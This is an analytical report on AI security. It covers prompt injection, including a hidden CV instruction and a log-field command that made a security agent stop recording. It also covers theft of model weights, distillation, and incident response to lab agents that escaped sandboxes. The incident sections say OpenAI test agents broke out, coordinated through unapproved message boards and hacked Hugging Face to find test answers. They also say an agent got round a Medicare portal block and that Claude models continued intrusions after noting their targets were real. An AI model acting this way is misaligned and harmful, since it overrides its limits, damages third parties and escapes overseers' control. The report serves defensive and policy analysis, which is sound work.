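Many engineers first understood prompt injection by comparing it to SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving instructions to databases. Suppose a website asks for a customer's name and inserts the answer into an instruction to look up that customer's orders. An attacker can type a name followed by a second instruction, such as one to delete every order, and the database may carry out both. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the instruction and the name separately, so the database treats whatever the attacker typed as a name, even if it contains an instruction.

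The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model whether a CV meets a job's requirements. The candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one continuous stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. It has no separate channel for data, so nothing guarantees that it will treat the candidate's sentence as part of the CV.

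Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions, or try to detect suspicious text. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but they depend on the model or a detector recognising it. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. He is judging current language models and does not claim to have proved this for every possible design.

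He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its greater permissions for the outsider's purposes. Engineers can normally fix the program. If they cannot fix the model, they can limit what it can do after someone deceives it. One rule is that a model reading text from someone should have no more permissions than that person. An assistant that reads emails from strangers would then lose access to any tool that its owner would not give to strangers.

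Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* reports a case where this rule would have helped. Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point described a business that used AI agents to search its security logs for signs of attack. The attackers wrote an instruction in a free-text field of a web request, telling the agent to stop recording activity from their address for ten minutes. The agent read the log, followed the instruction, and missed the attack. A filter might have caught the instruction, but an agent that could read the logs without being able to stop the recording would have been safer. The account comes from a security vendor, and Merveille did not name the business.

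Limiting permissions makes an email assistant less useful, since people want it partly to reply to strangers, book meetings and find documents. David C accepts that some uses may be unsuitable for language models if their owners cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also recommends logging the model's actions, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and defenders may notice the failed ones before one succeeds. Incident response covers what to do after an agent has caused damage.

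### How repeated attempts defeat a partial defence

A defence that stops 99% of attacks sounds strong, but attackers can try more than once. If the defence fails on each attempt with probability p, it holds with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it holds against all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a defence fails 1% of the time, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500. Reducing the failure rate to 0.1% lowers the chance after 500 attempts to 39%, but 5,000 attempts, which software can make cheaply, bring it back above 99%. By contrast, repeating an SQL injection attack does not help against a correct parameterised query, because the query removes that route into the database.

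The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, but real attempts are often related. Suppose that a certain trick always works on 1% of systems and never works on the other 99%. The average failure rate is still 1%, but an attacker who repeats the trick 500 times against one system has only a 1% chance of success. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of attacks may be the same attack repeated many times. A developer who counts each rewording as a separate test will overestimate how thoroughly the model has been tested.

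The formula can also underestimate the danger. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better on later attempts, and one who finds a trick that works can reuse it on other systems. But the defender can learn too, and may block an account after ten suspicious messages. The 63% and 99% figures are therefore best used as a warning about the risk of a small failure rate under persistent attack. To estimate the risk to a real system, a red team would have to let its attackers adapt and record how many attempts they needed.

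Developers often respond to a successful attack by training the model on examples of it. This is the closest equivalent to a patch for the model itself, but it is much less precise, because training changes numbers that also affect the model's other behaviour, while a software patch changes a known piece of code. Zorz reports that training on more prompt injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Developers therefore need to test a retrained model against new kinds of attack as well as those it trained on.

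### Publishing the flaw and updating every copy

Users normally learn from a published flaw report which version to install. If no corrected model exists, attackers learn what to try, while users can only restrict the model or stop using it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such flaws may need to be kept secret for longer and that more organisations may need to coordinate, although disclosure deadlines are already under pressure for other reasons.

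When a repair exists, installing it can be easier for a hosted model than for ordinary software. The developer replaces the model on its own servers, and every customer who uses that version gets the new one without doing anything. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but, as Sinha and colleagues note, cannot fix the copies already released.

Old copies of open-source software also stay in use without updates, so this problem is partly familiar. But a patch only works if the person who holds the copy wants to install it. A company whose open-weight assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection has good reason to install a safer version, while someone who downloaded a model to produce material that its safety training should block has no reason to install a version that blocks it better. The developer has to test for such flaws before release, because it may not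 be able to fix them later.

### Cloud flaws that leave no public record

Most frontier models run in data centres owned by cloud companies, whose own software has ordinary flaws. The companies usually fix these on their own servers and may never disclose them, because customers have nothing to install. In a brief on cloud security for AI, the Atlantic Council (2026) found that cloud providers do not comprehensively disclose flaws that need no action from customers. Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would issue CVE numbers for critical cloud flaws, but the companies decide which flaws are critical.

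A flaw without a CVE number cannot enter the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. In March 2026 this catalogue held 1,551 entries, compared with 339,010 in the National Vulnerability Database, so it is a useful guide to what needs attention first. A customer might also want to know about a flaw that has already been repaired. For example, an AI developer that stored its model weights on the affected service would need to check whether anyone had copied them before the repair.

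Other cloud companies also get no warning that they may have similar flaws. Google Cloud describes how its researchers found and fixed vulnerabilities in Vertex AI, its service for building and running models. They then found similar flaws in how another large provider adapts models for customers, and reported them. This depended on Google's researchers choosing to look. The Atlantic Council points out that no organisation systematically checks whether a flaw in one cloud also exists in others. Flaws in shared components are more visible. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz reported one in an NVIDIA toolkit that many clouds use to run AI programs in separate compartments, and it received a CVE number.

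The Atlantic Council recommends a government-backed system for sharing data on cloud flaws, with priority for those that affect several large providers. Coordinated disclosure can cover cloud flaws without a new concept because they have locations, owners and patches. The gap in records would shrink if providers recorded the flaws they already know about.

### Whether these problems are new to cybersecurity

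Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming is a branch of cyber red-teaming and should use its institutions. Real attackers take the easiest way into a system, whether through a model or a badly configured server. Most AI products are a model surrounded by ordinary software, so a team that tests only the model or only the software will miss attacks that combine both. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, similarly complain that AI testers concentrate on models and neglect the systems and people around them.

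Sinha and colleagues respond to the patching problem by arguing that cybersecurity already has flaws that nobody can patch. One example is Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, which save time by guessing what a program will do next and can leak secrets in the process. Another is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic. It is insecure by design, but too many networks depend on it for anyone to replace it. Engineers fix particular attacks where they can, make others harder to carry out, and add further layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI.

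They also propose recording such flaws the way software specialists record other weaknesses. A type of weakness gets an entry in a list called the Common Weakness Enumeration, and each case of it in a product gets a CVE number. Prompt injection could be the type, and each vulnerable application a case. Recent attacks fit this distinction. According to Clubic, defenders have adapted since researchers revealed EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, in 2025, but an expert at the security firm Sekoia thinks the basic method still works. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026, and attributes all four attacks to the same flaw.

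This is a good argument for keeping the reporting procedure and the people who run it, but a less convincing one for relying on patches. In cybersecurity, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, small code changes fix many flaws. Spectre and the Border Gateway Protocol are exceptions there, but many of the best-known flaws in AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues also say that harms such as toxic content go beyond traditional cyber risk, and recommend that red teams consult psychologists and other specialists about them.

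A buyer should ask what a model could do after a successful prompt injection, and should not rely on a developer's promise that the flaw is fixed. That advice would change if someone built a model that reliably kept instructions separate from data. Independent red teams could test such a model by attacking it repeatedly, with full knowledge of its defences and time to adapt their methods.

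## Protecting model weights from theft

Cybersecurity concepts fit the theft of model weights much better than they fit prompt injection. The weights are a file whose owner can decide who may read it, so copying it without permission breaches confidentiality in the ordinary sense. The file is worth stealing because a thief avoids the cost of training and needs only enough chips to run the copy. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief also escapes the developer's supervision, since the developer can't block dangerous requests to the copy or close the thief's account.

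RAND's report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, concentrates on the weights partly because they are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and any of them can remember it after leaving the company. The weights can be a trillion numbers, far too many to memorise, and most employees who work with a model don't need to read them because they can send it requests through a program that never gives them the file.

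### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, such as network break-ins, bribery and physical entry, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-equipped states. RAND then defined a security level for each class. It generally assigned a defence to the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it prevents. For example, eight of the 38 methods were probably beyond the three weakest classes, so a company needs defences against them only at the fourth and fifth levels. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

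| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
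| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on the rate of output, protection of weights while chips are using them, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

SL2 offers no specific protection against a company's own staff, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level, and SL3 adds this protection. At SL4, the company also relies on hardware instead of software for protection at the most important points. Ordinary encryption does not protect weights in use, because a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting the weights only inside an isolated part of the hardware. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step for protecting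 weights, though in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for production use.

SL5 would change how a company works. For example, if an important service failed, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

There is less evidence for the two highest levels than for the lower ones. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about the levels above. Some thought that SL3's measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. This disagreement is hard to settle from experience, because many national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Some experts also insisted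 that a company must reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

### The levels that companies have reached

RAND intended its lists as guidance, not a compliance regime, so there is no examination for reaching SL3. Statements about which companies have reached which level are estimates.

Anthropic strengthened its security when it released its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025. It described more than 100 controls, meant mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and employees' computers run only approved programs. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop similar attackers, but Anthropic said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

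According to a newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, frontier companies are broadly at SL3, a level that is supposed to stop criminal syndicates but would leave the companies exposed to states. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes most of these companies as vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well. If the institute is right, most have not fully reached SL3. Outsiders cannot easily check, because companies withhold details that would help attackers, which is partly why Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has redactions. No government appears to have published its own assessment of the companies' security levels.

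Companies may also consider a security level necessary without promising to reach it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry once models can either replace the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons or automate the work of large research teams. But Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations if other companies do not. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

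Anthropic has nevertheless explored stricter measures. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much productivity its staff would lose. The prototype did not include equally strict physical security. Anthropic plans to run some models in isolated environments soon and to complete most of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027. It warns that it cannot guarantee any specific level of protection against future attackers.

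OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026 while preparing a model called Astra. The company could not rule out that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. SiliconANGLE reports that the new measures particularly emphasize encrypting Astra's weights. Losing a model with such skills would be more dangerous, partly because a thief might use it to break into other companies.

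A detailed standard would make it easier for outsiders to judge these efforts. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, now in its first revision, sets requirements for AI data centres based on RAND's highest security level. An inspector could use such a standard to check a company's defences if the company granted access.

### How the size of the file helps the defender

Most secrets are small enough to send in an instant, but a frontier model's weights are not. Mistral AI, a French developer, gives its Large 4 model about 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, the file is about 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. The time needed to send it is:

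time in seconds = size in bits ÷ bits sent per second

Copying the weights would take 2 hours 20 minutes at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, so an intruder could finish before the morning shift arrived. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, it would take about 97 days, which would give the company more time to notice the theft.

In 2025, Anthropic introduced a preliminary version of this defence, which limits the flow of data out of the computers that hold the weights. Its security systems can also block unusual traffic. Anthropic wants to make the limit so low that even an intruder who controlled much of the system would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed.

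A company can calculate the limit from how long it expects to take to catch an intruder. A limit below about 14 megabits per second would make stealing this file take more than a week. However, RAND warns that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. To make the theft take two years, the company would need a limit of about 0.13 megabits per second, unless it had another way to notice the traffic.

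Traffic limits offer almost no protection to small secrets. A 10-kilobyte file of passwords takes less than a tenth of a second to send at 1 megabit per second. The techniques that developers use to improve their models are even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to such techniques, which are spread across code, documents and people's memories. Someone can reveal some of them by talking briefly or letting a visitor see a screen.

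Even for weights, limiting outgoing traffic has a drawback, because it also limits the answers a company can send its customers. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes, so a connection of 1 megabit per second can carry about 40 answers each second. That may be enough for a research team, but not for a service with millions of users. RAND's experts debated these limits heatedly. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to reconcile with legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

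If a company can keep the weights on a few machines that only send out answers, it can apply a tight limit to those machines without slowing the rest of its network. RAND's SL4 puts the limit in hardware, so an intruder who controls the software cannot raise it. The limit must also cover every copy of the weights. It does not stop a person from walking out with a storage device, so RAND also recommends banning devices near the equipment.

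### Copying a model without taking the file

A company can lose control of a model even if nobody steals its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the password that a program uses to reach a model, and had then used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of these models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which was reachable for about two weeks without the filters that would have blocked dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. The ordinary concept of access control still applies to such a case, because the contractors used a key they were not supposed to have.

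Distillation is harder to classify. A developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one so that it learns to answer similarly. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do it too, without breaking into a server, by collecting answers through the same interface as any customer. RAND counted distillation among 38 ways to steal a model, although the rival gets an imitation rather than the original file.

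Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three distillation campaigns by Chinese AI companies. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The questions focused on some of Claude's most distinctive skills, such as programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

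These accusations come from one company, Anthropic, against its competitors, and it also uses the episode to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. The grounds it gives include matching network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. In September 2026 it again named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the companies it accuses of copying, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

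The usual defences for weights would have done little against these campaigns. If each of the 16 million answers had been 1,000 words long, or about 6 kilobytes, they would have totalled about 96 gigabytes. That is less than a tenth of the size of the file in the Mistral example, and it would have left through the connection that serves paying customers. RAND's SL3 includes a cap on requests per set of credentials, but 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average only about 670 each, and a busy legitimate customer could easily make more.

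Saltzer and Schroeder would probably have called the campaigns unauthorised, since Anthropic's terms of service forbade them. But an access control system checks whether an account is allowed to query the model, and these accounts were. Anthropic objected to who the customers were and what they did with the answers, which it could discover only by comparing many requests, much as a bank looks for fraud.

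Anthropic has responded by building detectors for suspicious patterns across accounts, sharing warning signs with other companies and checking its customers' identities more carefully. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival without making them worse for ordinary customers. If that worked reliably, developers could rely less on detecting customers who intend to copy a model. Until then, access control needs to be extended to cover distillation, though it can stay much the same for protecting the weights themselves.

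### How long the secret is worth keeping

A stolen password stops working once its owner changes it, but stolen model weights keep working. The developer cannot recall them, just as it cannot recall an open-weight model after release. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Security teams usually plan to prevent breaches and to recover from them, but they have to rely almost entirely on prevention to protect weights.

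Secret model weights lose value even if nobody steals them, because other developers publish models that are nearly as good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

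The gap in cyberattack skills is similar or somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of 6 to 7 months in October 2026 for a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap has started to grow again.

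These figures suggest that defenders could aim to delay a theft until a comparable model is available to download, rather than keep the weights secret for ever. At 1 megabit per second, the theft in the Mistral example would take 97 days of a four-month lead, so the thief would have the file for less than a month before a comparable model was available. At 0.8 megabits per second, the theft would take about as long as the lead. The lead may be longer than four months if the thief takes a model before its release, because Epoch AI and AISI can only compare models they can test.

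SL4 and SL5 may be worth the investment because a secure data centre protects later models as well as the current one. This matters because the security would take years to build, while each model's secret lasts only for months. The lag is also partly a result of security, since it would be close to zero if anyone could take the weights of a new model on the day it was finished. Anthropic argues that its Chinese rivals owe a significant part of their recent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If so, better protection against distillation would lengthen the lag.

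A few months can also matter a great deal to people who defend computer systems. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its developer can give software makers access first, so they can fix many of those flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. The Decoder reports that AISI warned that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare. The last few months of progress may also include the most dangerous skills. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better on cyberattack tasks than the open-weight GLM-5.2 when AISI and its American counterpart tested it. But according to The Decoder, it was far behind the leading American models and could not complete the hardest exploits.

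A developer should therefore choose a security level based on what a thief could do with the model that nobody can do with models already available to download. For a writing assistant only slightly better than free alternatives, SL2 or SL3 may be enough, and the loss would fall mainly on the company. If a model can break into well-defended systems, a thief with a four-month lead could seriously harm people who never dealt with the developer. The case for SL4 would weaken if tests repeatedly showed open models reaching the same dangerous skills within a few weeks.

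## Responding when an AI agent causes the incident

When an organisation finds an intruder in its computers, it begins incident response, in which staff try to establish who attacked, what the attacker reached, how to contain the damage and whom to tell. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own AI agents had intruded into systems during internal tests. No employee had told the agents to enter those systems.

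The largest incident began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks. The company ran the agents without some of the safeguards in its public products, in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out, exchanged messages through unapproved channels, and searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Agents running on a research model not intended for release did most of this, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, did some of it.

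A month earlier, another OpenAI agent was researching Australian spending on medicine. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, blocked the agent from some information, and that the agent got around the block.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. In six test runs, the models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

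Most of what the public knows comes from the companies responsible. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Information about the warning signs in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI and the advisers it hired.

### Who attacked

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an "attacker" that used autonomous agents, and says the company did not know which model ran them. Hugging Face shut the intruder out and reported the incident to law enforcement. It could do both without knowing anyone's motives, because access can be unauthorised whatever the intruder intended.

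Calling the agent an "attacker" is misleading when investigators are trying to establish its motive, because someone looking for a thief would have no reason to examine how a test was scored. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's later report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The design of OpenAI's test explained its behavior. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Many agents already had an answer but kept going because they had inferred that the scoring program would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

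The agents also resembled insiders, since they ran on OpenAI's computers and later gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. An employer has to limit what insiders can reach, keep records of what they do and act on warnings. OpenAI fell short in acting on warnings. One of its teams noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what the agents had been doing. But employers usually deal with insiders one at a time. Roughly 1,200 agents took part in the July events and about 700 joined the attack, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Closing one agent's account would have left the same tendencies in the others running on the same model.

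The term "malware" fits one part of Anthropic's disclosure exactly. Claude published a harmful package in a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it during the roughly one hour it was available. The registry's security systems removed it automatically, and Anthropic later sent the registry's staff details to help them recognise it. A warning about that package would not stop the agent, which could write a different one on its next run.

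Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. "Misconfiguration" is a fair description of the open internet connection, and it gives the operator a clear duty to close the connection and look for others. But the models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs, although its written reasoning eventually identified the target as a real system.
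- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model stopped after finding evidence that its target was real.

Anthropic warns that three uncontrolled cases are not enough to establish that newer models are safer. Still, the cases show that an incident report should record the model's conduct separately from the configuration error, because closing a connection doesn't change how a model behaves. "Misconfiguration" also describes the OpenAI case poorly, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws.

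### Which person US hacking law holds responsible

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered who accesses a website when an agent visits it. Perplexity makes a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its online shop. A lower court ordered Perplexity to do so in March, and the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August 2026.

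The judges' reasoning had four main steps:

1. The word "whoever" refers to a person, which can include a company but not a piece of software. The Assistant is therefore a tool and cannot break this law itself.
2. To access a computer means to enter it. The Assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Exchanging pictures and instructions does not by itself amount to entry.
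3. The person who enters Amazon's computers is therefore the user, with the Assistant's help.
4. If a criminal law is ambiguous, courts must read it in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could also have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position and welcomed the ruling. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the facts presented so far. It left open whether a developer could control an agent so closely that the developer would be the one entering, and whether Perplexity could be liable under other kinds of law.

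The ruling is harder to apply to the laboratories' incidents because there was no shopper. OpenAI built the model, set the task and ran the agents, so it cannot blame a customer's instructions, and if anyone was the user, it was OpenAI. The law's "whoever" can be a company, but the law also requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI decided to enter Hugging Face's systems. Techdirt reports a general view that charges are unlikely, partly for this reason.

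Techdirt compares the ruling with the case of Robert Morris, whose self-spreading program took down parts of the internet in 1988. A court convicted him under the same Act, although he had not meant to cause the disruption. Techdirt distinguishes the two cases because Morris wrote and released the program himself, while Perplexity's agent acts for a user. This distinction does not help the laboratories much, since they also wrote and ran their own agents. Their better argument is that Morris chose to release his program, whereas they were trying to keep theirs contained.

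In Anthropic's case, a prosecutor would also have to consider Irregular, which supplied the environment. Anthropic made the model and wrote its instructions, and it says that neither company knew about the open connection. Australian law may lead to a different answer. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, a government taskforce will consider whether the Medicare intrusion was a crime and whether the country's laws suit AI agents.

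### What the agents reached, and how to contain them

The usual methods of finding out what an intruder reached still work. Hugging Face found that the agents had entered a limited set of internal datasets and taken several credentials, but found no sign that they had altered its public models. The company used a language model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events of the agents' activity. This took hours, and the company says it would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. A security team can prepare by choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

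The other intrusions were smaller. On the Medicare portal, the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. The developers worked out much of this from transcripts of their agents' actions. Victims of ordinary attacks rarely get such a complete record, so the developer's cooperation is unusually valuable.

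A victim normally contains an attack by closing the flaw, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing stolen credentials. Hugging Face did all of this, but it could not stop the agents, which were active in OpenAI's network until 19 July. That day, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests. OpenAI later encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. A developer that knows its agents are responsible can stop hundreds of them at once, which no victim of a human gang can do to its attackers. If the same agents had run on an open-weight model, there might have been no developer able to stop them.

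OpenAI's first attempt at containment failed because it dealt only with the infrastructure. In early July, the security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service that the agents had misused, which happened to delete their message board. The company then restarted its cyberattack tests, and by 8 July the agents had built another board. Rebuilding a machine can remove an intruder, but OpenAI's tests kept producing new agents.

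OpenAI has since changed its rules for the most severe alerts. Staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Whom to tell, and how long it took

Times in the table run from the start of each intrusion. Anthropic says only that its earliest incidents were in April, so its row gives a range. The Medicare dates are from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

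| Incident | Developer discovered it | Developer first notified the victim | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 10 July | 20 July, after 10 days | By 21 July, within a day | 11 days at most |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | 11 August, after 54 days | 10 September, 30 days later | 84 days |
| Anthropic's earliest incidents, April | 24 July, after 85 to 114 days | 27 July, 3 days later | 88 to 117 days |

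Hugging Face is the only victim known to have noticed the intrusion before hearing from the developer. Anthropic reached two of its three victims, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. Australia's systems also failed to detect the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

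Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found all three incidents within two days of starting. The evidence was already in its records, so the long delay was mostly because the company hadn't looked.

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion while reviewing billions of runs. ITPro reports that OpenAI said it spent the month between discovery and notification validating and investigating the facts. That may explain why a full report took time, but Anthropic's example suggests that a company can warn a victim before it finishes investigating.

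The warning then took time to reach anyone senior. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for reports of security flaws. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent. The email said that an OpenAI model had read internal files on the server, but Services Australia at first handled it as a report of a flaw. Contacting the agency's security staff directly might have saved several days.

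Ordinary breach-notification rules would not have sped this up much, because they apply mainly to the organisation that holds the data. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* says that Services Australia has 30 days to assess a suspected breach of personal information. An audit found that it had processed only 27% of confirmed breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025. But an agency cannot assess an intrusion it has not noticed, and no personal information appears to have been involved here. When an agent causes the incident, the company that runs the agent should have the first duty to report it.

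Australia plans to require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately, and to create a regulator that could penalise them. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the government has accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review and plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting of intrusions by their agents.

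### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but the Institute for Law & AI argues that it is unclear whether the Act required this, because that depends largely on how the Act defines a serious incident.

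The Act distinguishes a model, which is essentially a set of weights, from an AI system, which puts a model to some use. Legislators wrote the definition for systems, then added rules for models after the release of ChatGPT without adapting it. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
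- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The institute considers harm to property the only plausible category of harm in the Hugging Face incident. But "property" in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects, and the agents didn't damage any. A literal reading of the definition would therefore exclude one of the year's best-known AI incidents.

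The Commission's guidelines interpret "serious incident" more broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. One of their examples is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, from which the institute infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, contains similar wording. The broader reading is sensible because the AI Office needs to know about dangerous behaviour before somebody dies or a power station fails. However, neither the guidelines nor the code binds companies or courts.

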